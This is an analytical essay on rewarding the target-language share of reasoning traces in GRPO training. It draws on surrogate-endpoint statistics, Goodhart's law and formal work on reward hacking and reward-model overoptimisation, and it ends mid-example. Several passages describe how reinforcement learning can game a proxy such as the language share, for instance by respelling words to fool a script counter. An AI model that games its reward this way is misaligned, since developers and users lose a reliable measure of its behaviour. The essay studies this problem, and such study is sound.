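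NVIDIA's design penalizes any mixing, which in effect requires a share of 100%. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave a response to a mathematics problem −1 if its reasoning contained tokens from a language other than the question's. Otherwise, it earned 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They excluded non-English problems from this stage because they increased mixing, so the target language was English. A trace of 16,000 tokens, a typical length in this training, gets the same penalty whether it contains one Chinese word or is entirely in Chinese.

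On coding problems, the same penalty made the model worse, and the team changed the reward for a mixed response from −1 to 0. They suggest the harm came from groups in which every rollout was either wrong or mixed. Suppose three rollouts are wrong but entirely in English, and one passes all the tests but contains a Chinese word. With the penalty, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −1. The three failures each get an advantage of about +0.58 and the working program gets −1.73, so training makes the failures more likely. With a reward of 0 for mixing, all four rewards are equal and the group has no effect.

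The rewards used by Zhang and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues can produce the same pattern when the only correct rollout is in the wrong language. Liu and colleagues reduce the problem by changing which groups the model learns from. If all the rollouts for a question are wrong, they show the model the first 200 or so tokens of one of its own correct English solutions and sample again in the target language. If that doesn't produce a correct answer, they discard the group. They would still keep a group whose one correct rollout is in English, because they check only the answer.

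The rewards compare as follows, assuming that each response is well formed and entirely in one language. DeepSeek's figures are again based on an assumed reward of 1 for a correct answer, and they exclude the format reward.

| Design | Correct, target language | Correct, other language | Wrong, target language | Wrong, other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *Magistral* | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
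| PCS | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| M-Thinker | 1 to 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| R3S | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Nemotron-Cascade, mathematics | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Nemotron-Cascade, code | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under Magistral and PCS, the model gets a higher average reward for using another language if it is sufficiently more accurate in that language. Under the other designs, it gets at least as high an average reward for using the target language, however much accuracy it loses by doing so.

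NVIDIA needed a different penalty for the stage in which a model trained on human preferences scores the responses, because those scores have no fixed range. A response that mixed languages in reply to an English prompt got the lowest score in the batch minus 10. This guarantees that the mixed response ranks last, but it also affects the others in its group. Suppose seven unmixed responses score −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the eighth is mixed and gets −15. The −15 lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation. The best unmixed response then has an advantage of 0.67 and the worst has 0.07, so training makes even the worst one slightly more likely. Without the mixed response, their advantages would be +1.5 and −1.5.

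### When every answer in the group is correct

A small weight on the share might seem to guarantee that language has only a small effect, but the GRPO formula doesn't guarantee this. Suppose every rollout in a group is correct and rollout *i* has share *s*ᵢ. Its reward is 1 + λ*s*ᵢ. The mean reward is 1 + λ*s̄*, where *s̄* is the mean share, and the standard deviation is λ times the standard deviation of the shares, σₛ. The advantage is then

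$$A_i = \frac{(1 + \lambda s_i) - (1 + \lambda \bar{s})}{\lambda \sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

Correctness cancels because every rollout has it, and the weight cancels because it multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction. Shares of 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96 give advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, whether λ is 1 or 0.001. (A program that calculates the standard deviation by dividing by G − 1 instead of G would get about ±1.16 and ±0.39. One that adds a small constant to the denominator would depart from the result at very small weights.)

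The correct trace with a share of 0.90 is therefore pushed down almost as hard as the wrong English answer in the earlier group of four, which had an advantage of −1.36 at a weight of 0.5. In a trace of 100 words, the difference between 0.90 and 0.96 is six words, which could be names or technical terms in Latin letters. The advantages would be the same even if the shares were closer together, at 0.930, 0.932, 0.934 and 0.936.

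If one answer in the group is wrong, the weight λ affects the advantages again. Suppose the rollout with a share of 0.92 is wrong and λ is 0.5. Its advantage is −1.73, and the three correct rollouts have advantages between 0.54 and 0.61. The difference in advantage between the rollouts with shares of 0.90 and 0.96 is now 0.07, down from 2.68 when all four answers were correct.

All this follows from the formulas, not from measurements of a training run. It implies that the pressure on language changes as the model improves. Under an accuracy-only reward, a group in which every answer is correct has no effect on the model. With the share added, such a group has a full-sized effect that depends only on language, and these groups become more common as the model masters its training problems. A group in which every answer is wrong also has this effect if wrong answers earn the share.

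Whether this happens in practice depends on the version of GRPO. The formulas in DeepSeek-R1 and NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) divide by the group's standard deviation. *Magistral* subtracts the group's mean but then divides by the standard deviation across a minibatch, which contains rollouts from many groups. If the minibatch's standard deviation were 0.4 and the weight λ were 0.5, the shares from 0.90 to 0.96 would produce advantages of only about −0.04 to 0.04, and a smaller weight would shrink them further. The weight would cancel out only if every group in the minibatch consisted of equally correct rollouts.

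Removing the groups also works. For mathematics, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA dropped all but a small random sample of the problems that the model had solved every time or never during the previous pass through the data. Mistral removed groups in which every answer got the same reward. This filter removes fewer groups once language affects the reward, because under Mistral's formula a group of correct answers stays in if only some of them earned the language bonus.

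A threshold limits the pressure in another way. If correct rollouts earn a bonus for a share of at least 0.90, all four in the example earn it. Their rewards are then equal and their advantages are zero, so training no longer pushes the model to replace its remaining foreign words. If the threshold is 0.95, only the rollout at 0.96 earns the bonus. Its advantage is 1.73 and the others get −0.58, and these figures don't depend on the size of the bonus either. The threshold controls when the pressure stops, but while a group has correct answers on both sides of the threshold, the pressure is as strong as with a continuous reward.

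### Raising the threshold during training

If a fixed threshold is high, a model that reasons mostly in English will almost never earn the bonus, and if it is low, the model can stop improving early. PCS starts with a low threshold and raises it as the model adapts.

The researchers first fine-tuned a model on English solutions with 30% of the lines translated into the target language, which taught it to mix the two languages. Reinforcement learning then began with a threshold of 10%, so a correct response earned the full 1.1 if at least a tenth of its steps were in the target language. Every 40 training steps, the program checked whether at least 90% of the correct, well-formed responses met the current threshold. If they did, it raised the threshold by 10 percentage points, up to a maximum of 95%. Reaching 95% takes nine increases, so a model could get there after 360 of the 600 training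 steps at the earliest.

The reason for raising the threshold follows from the GRPO formula. Once nearly every correct response earns the bonus, the bonus no longer distinguishes between them. With a higher threshold, some responses miss the bonus, so the model can again learn about language from it. The threshold rises only after 90% pass, so a model that adapts slowly has more time.

Many versions of GRPO include a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference copy, which helps keep training stable. The PCS researchers found that this penalty slowed the change of language, so they replaced the reference copy with the current model whenever the distance between the two passed a set limit, and applied a light penalty after that. Performance fell substantially when they removed both the replacement and the penalty.

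To test the schedule, *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* compares PCS with a variant called PCS-Dense, which has no threshold. A correct response earns

$$R = 1 + 0.1 \times \text{step-level share}$$

and the payments for wrong or badly formed responses stay the same. The share rose faster with PCS-Dense, but accuracy was lower than with PCS at every point in training. It was only slightly better than with a fixed 0.1 bonus for whole responses in the target language. The researchers think that the continuous reward pushed the model to change languages before it had learned to carry its English reasoning over.

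The weight in PCS-Dense was only 0.1, so a small weight does not ensure a gentle change of language. The cancellation in the GRPO formula could help explain why. In a group of correct answers, PCS-Dense ranks every response by its share and gives the differences their full effect from the first step, while PCS does so only around the current threshold. But the experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because PCS-Dense removes both the threshold and the gradual schedule. A run with a fixed threshold of 95% would be needed to tell which of them protected accuracy.

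## What would make a statistic a valid stand-in for the objective?

Developers who reward the target-language share assume that it can stand in for readable reasoning. That assumption could mean three different things.

The claim that the share of target-language tokens is a proxy for readability has three versions. The weakest, the correlation claim, is that in text models have already written, reasoning traces with a higher share tend to be more readable. The measurement claim is stronger: shares differ between traces because readability differs, and not because of something else, such as how hard the problems were. The training claim is that if developers change a model so that its share rises, its reasoning will become more readable. Only the training claim justifies using the share as a reward, because a reward changes the model.

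The correlation claim can be true when the training claim is false. Wang and colleagues found that models mix languages more on harder problems, and reasoning about hard problems may be difficult to follow in any language. The share would then correlate with readability even if foreign words didn't make traces harder to read, and removing them wouldn't help readers. The training claim can also be true when the measurement claim is false. Among traces that are all above 95%, the share may barely help identify the readable ones, but raising it from zero could still help a Ukrainian speaker whose model has switched entirely to English.

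### Measuring something without an agreed definition

Psychologists faced the measurement problem long ago, because nobody can state exactly what anxiety or intelligence is. Some tests don't need such a definition. If scores on a block test predict good work, an employer can use them even if the employer doesn't care whether applicants can manipulate blocks. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with the harder case, in which no available outcome fully defines the quality of interest. The paper calls such a quality a construct, and readable reasoning is one.

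Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation, but the claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety has rivals. The test might measure academic ambition, in which case a financial threat should give different results. If the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of how tense the students are, but hardly at all with the students' career aims, the anxiety interpretation becomes more plausible and the ambition one less so. Cronbach and Meehl call the web of expected relationships a nomological network, and an interpretation of a test is supported when the results match the relationships it predicts.

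A network of predictions about readable reasoning would include some that are easy to test. Translating the English parts of a mixed trace into Ukrainian should help readers who know only Ukrainian and make little difference to bilingual ones. Shuffling the sentences should make a trace harder for everyone to follow. The share of target-language tokens fails on the second prediction because shuffling doesn't change it, so at best it measures one component of readability.

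People also have to agree on what they want to measure. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. The same evidence can convince one of them that a test is valid and the other that it isn't. "Reasoning in the user's language" is ambiguous in the same way. A high share of Greek tokens is good evidence that a model obeyed an instruction to write in Greek, but much weaker evidence that a Greek speaker could find a mistake in the argument.

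Human ratings may not settle whether a statistic is valid, because, as Cronbach and Meehl warn, the standard of comparison may be no better than the test. In their example, a psychiatrist calls an easy-going patient rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. They also describe how people can come to trust a measure more than the judgements that first supported it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with the sense of touch, and later trusted them more than touch because the readings were more consistent and fitted a theory of heat. A word counter is also more consistent than a human reader, but no comparable body of results and theory justifies preferring its count when the two disagree.

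Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to estimate how valid a test is, not just declare it valid. Suppose a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which by definition isn't part of creativity. The squared correlation is 0.16, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant and at most 84% can reflect creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with performance on a task that requires some creativity, the same calculation gives 36% as a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed this advice, which leaves the validity of many popular measures unknown.

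### Agreement with the right things

Two measures can correlate highly because of how researchers collected them. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, give an example from a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Other children's ratings of a child's courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of the same child's honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings seem to have reflected a general opinion of the child much more than courtesy in particular.

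Campbell and Fiske therefore proposed measuring several qualities by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. Ratings of courtesy should correlate clearly with a word-association test of courtesy, which is convergent evidence. They should also correlate more strongly with that test than with ratings of honesty or a word-association test of honesty, which is discriminant evidence. The pattern of correlations among the qualities should be much the same whichever method researchers use.

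A measure can fail by correlating too strongly with something it was supposed to differ from. One test of "social intelligence" had three parts that correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, while its vocabulary part correlated at 0.47 with the vocabulary part of a general test of mental alertness. These results gave no reason to think the social intelligence test measured a separate ability.

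By this standard, agreement between different versions of the share is weak evidence. The share of words and the share of letters both come from programs that label text by language, so they ought to agree. Campbell and Fiske call agreement between very similar methods reliability, and reserve validity for agreement between methods that are as different as possible. A more convincing test would compare the share with a measure that uses no language labels, such as whether a reader can predict the answer from half a trace or find an error that a researcher planted in it.

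There is little evidence of this kind. Srivastava and Singh found no relation between mixing measures and annotators' readability ratings, but the annotators rated only ten sentences. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had a language model judge the grammar of free-form Greek from four models, before and after teaching the models to reason in Greek. The counts are out of 57 or 58 items.

| Model | Greek traces after fine-tuning | Grammatical before | Grammatical after |
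|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 98.0% | 41/58 | 42/58 |
| Gpt-OSS | 98.1% | 32/57 | 40/58 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 98.1% | 12/58 | 29/58 |
| NemotronH | 97.4% | 13/58 | 27/57 |

The fine-tuned models have almost the same share of Greek traces, but the proportion of grammatical items ranges from under half to nearly three-quarters. Qwen went from never reasoning in Greek to almost always doing so, but its grammar score rose by one item. The judge assessed separate pieces of writing, not the reasoning traces, so the results are only indirect evidence about readable reasoning. Still, they show that the share of Greek traces can't distinguish a model that writes Greek well from one that often makes grammatical mistakes.

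### Independence from length

The share probably should not measure trace length. Kirouane and Petrocheilos redefined or dropped any behavioural metric whose correlation with trace length was 0.6 or more in either direction, rather than report it with a caveat. This rule removed three of their seven planned dimensions.

They adopted it after trying to measure how often models got stuck repeating themselves. Repetition makes a trace longer, and longer traces have more room for repetition. Dividing repetitions by tokens did not solve this, because the resulting rate still correlated with length at 0.44 to 0.85. A finding that fine-tuning had made a model loop 29 times less turned out to be an effect of length alone.

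To solve this, they compared traces for the same question. For questions that at least 80% of the models had answered correctly, they counted how often each model wrote at least three times the median length for that question. The original Qwen did so on 98.0% of these easy questions, and the fine-tuned versions on 0.2% to 12%. Because every model faced the same questions, difficulty can't explain the gap.

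The cut-off of 0.6 is lenient by Cronbach and Meehl's arithmetic, because a metric just below it can still share 35% of its variation with length. The result also depends on which traces go into the calculation. The original Qwen model's median trace was 1,010 words long, compared with 150 for a version fine-tuned to reason in Greek. Pooling the two sets would probably show that a higher Greek share went with much shorter text. The relationship would differ for Gpt-OSS, whose fine-tuned traces were slightly longer in words than the originals. The share of Greek traces rose to about 98% for both models, so the share does not simply measure length. Within either fine-tuned model, nearly every trace is almost entirely Greek, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything.

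Even a good measure of readability would correlate with trace length if hard problems led to longer traces and more language mixing, and the mixing confused readers. Comparing traces for the same question, as GRPO does, removes much of the effect of difficulty. A developer who wants to reward the share therefore needs to know whether it correlates with readability among several answers to one question, because a correlation across a whole test set could be high for other reasons.

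Even if a statistic identifies bad writing, changing it may make the model worse. Kirouane and Petrocheilos applied a penalty that suppressed repetition in both the original and the fine-tuned model. The original lost 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, which is within the noise, while the fine-tuned model lost 9.7. They concluded that some of the fine-tuned model's repetition was part of its reasoning.

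### From measuring to coaching

Cronbach and Meehl discuss using the effects of coaching to check a test's validity. An intelligence test still measures intellectual ability if coaching raises pupils' scores and also improves their thinking at school, but it is a poor measure if coaching raises only the scores. Rewarding a language model for its share of target-language tokens is a form of coaching, with thousands of scored attempts, so a similar check applies.

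Whether a statistic is a valid stand-in depends partly on how developers raise it. A teacher who explains fractions and one who drills pupils on last year's paper might raise the same mathematics score by the same amount, with very different effects on what the pupils understand. A developer can likewise raise the share of Greek tokens by training a model to imitate well-written Greek solutions or by rewarding it for using Greek words. Evidence that the first method improves readability doesn't show that the second does.

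Medical researchers face a version of this problem when they want to know whether a treatment prevents deaths, because waiting for deaths often takes years. They may therefore measure a surrogate endpoint that responds sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. If the treatment improves the surrogate, they would like to conclude that it also improves the true outcome.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict condition for when they may do so. Let *X* be the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *Y* the true outcome. Prentice wrote the condition in terms of rates over time, but its simplest form is

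$$P(Y \mid S, X) = P(Y \mid S)$$

Prentice required that once we know a patient's surrogate value, also knowing which treatment the patient received should not help us predict the outcome. Prentice also required the surrogate to carry some information about the outcome, because otherwise an effect on the surrogate would not imply any effect on the outcome. For language models, the treatment *X* is whether training rewarded the share, the surrogate *S* is a trace's share, and the outcome *Y* is whether a user can read the trace. Under the first condition, a trace with a share of 98% is equally likely to be readable whether or not the model was trained to produce high shares.

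Prentice stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Smoking history may be a reasonable surrogate for lung cancer when comparing educational programmes, since these work by getting people to smoke less, but it would be useless for comparing drugs that prevent cancer in some other way. An experiment can therefore establish that the share is a good reward only for a particular type of training, and perhaps only for models that start in a similar condition.

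### Why correlation is not enough

Fleming and DeMets (1996) warn in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials: Are We Being Misled?* that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". They require the treatment's effect on the surrogate to predict its effect on the true outcome, which is a much stronger condition than correlation.

*A Perfect Correlate Does Not a Surrogate Make* (Baker and Kramer, 2003) shows that even a perfect correlation with the outcome does not make a surrogate valid. If surrogate and outcome lie on one straight line among treated patients and on a different one among untreated patients, the correlation is perfect within each group, but the treatment can still move the surrogate and the outcome in opposite directions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a trace's readability score equals its percentage of target-language tokens before training and half that percentage afterwards.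 If training raises the average percentage from 60 to 98, the average readability score falls from 60 to 49.

A treatment can improve a surrogate that goes with better outcomes and still make the outcome worse. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named this the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for Surrogate End Points*, and it has happened with real treatments. Hormone replacement therapy lowers cholesterol, and people with low cholesterol generally have less heart disease, so doctors long assumed that the therapy would protect the heart. Baker and Kramer cite a randomised trial in which it increased cardiac events. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a similar case, in which a drug reduced irregular heartbeats, which are correlated with cardiac death, but later trials found that it raised the risk of cardiac death.

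Surrogates are sometimes reliable. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, give the example of the diabetes drug Jardiance. US regulators approved it because of its effect on blood glucose, and later results showed that it also reduced cardiovascular deaths. They contrast Jardiance with aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that cleared visible plaque from the brain but did not help patients.

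### The paradox with invented numbers

The same thing could happen to a reasoning model. In this invented example, Ukrainian speakers read 100 traces that a model produced before it was trained with a reward for the share of target-language tokens, and 100 that it produced afterwards.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Traces entirely in Ukrainian | 60 | 98 |
| Readable traces among these | 48 (80%) | 54 (55%) |
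| Mixed traces | 40 | 2 |
| Readable traces among these | 16 (40%) | 1 (50%) |
| All readable traces | 64 | 55 |

The correlation claim is true before training, when traces entirely in Ukrainian are twice as likely to be readable as mixed ones. If those rates had stayed the same, the move to 98 Ukrainian traces would have produced about 79 readable traces. Instead, the number of readable traces falls from 64 to 55.

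*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the surrogate paradox. First, a higher surrogate value must go with a better outcome. It does here, though after training the comparison rests on only two mixed traces. Second, the treatment must not lower the surrogate, and here training raises it. Third, among cases with the same surrogate value, the treated ones must do at least as well as the untreated ones. This condition fails, because the proportion of all-Ukrainian traces that users could read fell from 80% to 55% after training. Prentice's criterion fails for the same reason, since the chance that users can read an all-Ukrainian trace still depends on which model wrote it.

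Baker and Kramer describe how such a fall could happen. Some adenomas (growths in the bowel) can turn into cancer, while others are harmless. A drug could reduce the total number of adenomas but increase the proportion that are dangerous. Responses written entirely in Ukrainian are similarly mixed. They include clear explanations, clumsy word-for-word translations and padding, and training can change the proportions while the share of Ukrainian tokens stays at 100%. Goodhart's law is the usual name for the wider tendency of measures to become unreliable once people optimise them.

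Hsiao and colleagues propose working out how far the relationship between surrogate and outcome would have to shift before the treatment did harm. In the invented example, one mixed trace is readable, so 63 of the 98 Ukrainian traces would need to be readable to match the original total of 64. The readable proportion of Ukrainian traces could therefore fall from 80% to about 64% before the reward did net damage. If small changes in training could plausibly cause a drop that large, the share is a risky reward.

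How much harm a reward for target-language tokens can do depends on the model's starting point. If a model has collapsed into English, as Llama did on Ukrainian questions, even badly written Ukrainian would help a user who knows no English. The paradox is a greater danger for a model that already reasons mostly in Ukrainian, with a few borrowed terms, because rewarding the last few percentage points can disturb a lot of readable text.

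*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarises three questions that the statistician Tyler VanderWeele suggested for spotting the danger in advance. The first is whether the treatment might harm the outcome by some route other than the surrogate. Rewarding the share might, for example, lead a model to leave out steps that it has difficulty expressing in Ukrainian. The second is whether some other factor could explain the correlation, as problem difficulty could here. The third is whether the treatment changes the surrogate in the same cases where the surrogate affects the outcome. Training might raise the average share without helping users if it replaced isolated technical terms that they already understood but left the long English passages that they couldn't read.

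### What evidence each claim would need

The correlation claim would be the easiest to test. Researchers would need several traces for each question, covering a wide range of target-language shares, from models that weren't rewarded for the share. People who know only the target language would then say which traces they could follow, without seeing the shares. A clear relationship between the share and whether readers could follow the trace, among traces for the same question, would support the claim.

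To support the measurement claim, researchers would have to rule out other explanations for the relationship. They could translate the foreign words in traces without changing the argument, then test whether monolingual readers were better at finding errors. They could also check whether the share correlates more strongly with these readers' performance than with length or difficulty. Even good results would apply only to the counting method tested, since a share of steps and a share of words can rank the same traces differently.

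Testing the claim about training requires a training experiment. Researchers would train copies of one model, some with a reward for the share and some without, and have people judge whether the traces are readable. They would compare the proportion of readable traces overall and among traces with the same share, where Prentice's criterion could fail. Kirouane and Petrocheilos included a useful control in their own training experiment, a copy that received random rewards. The proportion of answers lacking the requested answer line fell only from 24.1% to 22.1% with random rewards, but fell to 2.5% with rewards for correctness, format and finishing on time. The larger improvement therefore did not come merely from running more training steps.

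Their experiment also had a version with a reward for language consistency, but that version can't test the training claim for the share. The model already reasoned in Greek on about 98% of Greek questions, and the reward didn't raise that figure, so the experiment couldn't show whether raising it affects readability. A better test would start with a model that often switches out of the target language.

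One such experiment would be only one trial. Medical statisticians prefer to check across many trials whether larger effects on the surrogate go with larger effects on the outcome, which *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* calls trial-level surrogacy. The equivalent here would be to train with different models, languages and reward designs, and measure how much each run changed the share and the proportion of traces that people could read. The fifteen runs in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* have the right structure, but that study measured the share and accuracy, not readability.

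Hsiao and colleagues point out that researchers can check the conditions that guard against the paradox only in a study that measured the true outcome. Applying the result to a new study means assuming that the relationship between surrogate and outcome hasn't changed. In reinforcement learning the model changes at every step, so readers' approval of its traces at step 200 does not validate the share of target-language tokens as a proxy at step 2,000.

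## Why can optimisation break the link between proxy and objective?

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, in a discussion of monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version explains the collapse, which can happen for more than one reason. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms. Each could affect how well the share of target-language tokens works as a proxy.

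### Four ways the link can break

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. In the simplest model, the measure is the goal plus a random error, so selecting traces with high scores also favours traces whose errors happen to raise their scores. A Thai trace might have a high share because its explanations are all in Thai, or because it happened not to mention Cauchy or Dijkstra. If the errors are normally distributed and vary as much as the goal does, a trace two points above average on the measure is on average only one point above average on the goal. Selection therefore still improves the goal, but by less than it raises the measure.

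Extremal Goodhart occurs when the measure reaches values where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed, whose relationship to height changes above a certain layer of the atmosphere. In a Thai trace, raising the share of Thai tokens from 30% to 90% mostly means removing English passages that a Thai speaker can't read. Raising it from 97% to 100% may mean removing names and technical terms that the reader knows. A developer who had studied only the lower range would wrongly expect the last three percentage points to help too.

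In the causal form, someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal, like a teacher who raises pupils' grades without teaching them anything. If the share correlates with readability only because both depend on how hard the problem is, replacing the English words with Thai ones would raise the share but leave the argument just as hard to follow. This problem arises when a developer changes how the texts are produced, whereas noise and extreme values can cause trouble even when the developer only chooses among existing texts.

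Adversarial Goodhart involves other people or systems with their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Suppose a company buys whichever model has the highest published share of Thai tokens. A supplier could respell English words in Thai letters so that a script-based counter treats them as Thai. Reinforcement learning can produce the same result without any intention to cheat, because it reinforces whatever behaviour raised the reward.

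### Is any proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising a proxy could never do harm. They compare policies, meaning the rules by which a system chooses its actions. A language model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to each next token. Let *J*(π) be the average reward that policy π earns. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

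$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

A proxy is unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher proxy score never lowers the true score. The share of target-language tokens is hackable if one version of a model could have a higher average share than another but less readable traces on average.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the robot's owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one, but it becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, on a random half of days, averages 0.5 on both the proxy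 and the true reward, while one that cleans only the kitchen every day scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the first robot higher, although its true reward is lower.

The researchers' main theorem shows that the problem extends beyond this example. If a pair of rewards is unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random), then either one reward gives every policy the same score or both rewards rank all policies in the same order. In the second case the rewards are called equivalent, and the proxy is as hard to specify as the objective.

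The proof is simplest when a policy can be a mixture of other policies. Suppose the best possible model averages 1 on both share and readability, and the worst averages 0 on both. A third model averages 0.9 on share and 0.6 on readability. A fourth uses the best model for 75% of its answers and the worst for the other 25%, so it averages 0.75 on both. The third model has a higher share than the fourth but is less readable. Whenever a model's two scores differ, some mixture scores between them, so a proxy is unhackable only if its scores always agree with the true ones. Skalse and colleagues use a longer argument to extend the result to policies that can't be mixed. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem by looking for a small change to a policy that raises one average and lowers the other.

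Shuffling a trace's sentences changes its readability but not its share of target-language tokens, so the two aren't equivalent and the share is hackable. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the definition counts any disagreement between proxy and objective, however small, even over pairs of policies that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked.

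### What restricting the policies changes

The problem remains even if every model under consideration already has a high share. The theorem still holds for the set of all policies within a small margin of the best proxy score, and for the set of policies that almost always choose the same action. The proof requires only that a policy's probabilities can be adjusted slightly in any direction, and both sets allow this.

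For a finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this theorem by adding a condition that excludes some special cases, such as a list containing only two policies and mixtures of them. The theorem does not show that the share of target-language tokens is such a proxy.

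In practice, the finite list could be the copies a developer saved of a model during training. If readers rated the traces from ten copies, the developer could compare all 45 pairs and see whether a higher share ever went with lower readability. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the smallest such list, a reference policy and the policy that is best by the proxy. If the proxy's best policy is at least as good as the reference policy by the true reward, the pair of rewards is unhackable on that list. This comparison is a useful check of the finished model, but it doesn't show that training for longer would be safe. Skalse and colleagues likewise recommend using learned rewards to train a model in a controlled setting, then validating it before deployment.

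### What happens to the qualities a proxy omits

Proxies often leave out things that people value, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses when this becomes harmful. In its model, several valuable attributes compete for limited resources, and the proxy includes only some of them. If the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the optimiser could reduce it further to improve an attribute that the proxy includes.

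Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four. In their example, the sum of the squares can't exceed 100, and no attribute can fall below 0. Suppose that the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7 (these values are invented) and that the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. As the proxy rises, total value first goes from 16 to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, then falls to about 14.1, when the first two reach 7.07 and the others reach 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the final state can be arbitrarily bad if the omitted attributes can fall far enough. Their condition is, roughly, that no attribute can go to an extreme while total value stays acceptable.

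A reasoning model has limited resources too. Greek takes more tokens per word than English, so a model that switches to Greek under a fixed token limit may have to leave out explanations. The share doesn't measure completeness, so it would not discourage this. But once a trace is entirely in Greek, its share is at the maximum and removing another explanation can't raise it, so the step in the proof that drives attributes the proxy omits to their minimum no longer works. The share still gives no reason to preserve these attributes, though other parts of the reward, such as accuracy, may protect some of them.

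### The gold-model experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which are trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this "gold" model and trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimised language models against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

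They tracked the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a model's probabilities have moved from where they started:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here π₀ is the original model, π is the optimised one, and the sum runs over all possible responses *y*. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. If a model used to reason in Ukrainian half the time and now always does, with its Ukrainian traces otherwise unchanged, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. If it used to reason in Ukrainian only 1% of the time, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

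The researchers optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* responses and the proxy picks one, without any change to the model. The divergence for best-of-*n* is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fitted the average gold score, measured relative to the original model:

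$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The values of α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how much over-optimisation lowers it.

Each score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-*n*, the slope is α − 2β*d*, so the peak is at *d* = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. The score returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log *d* − β, so the peak is at *d* = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β exp(α/β − 1). The score returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

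With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-*n* curve gives:

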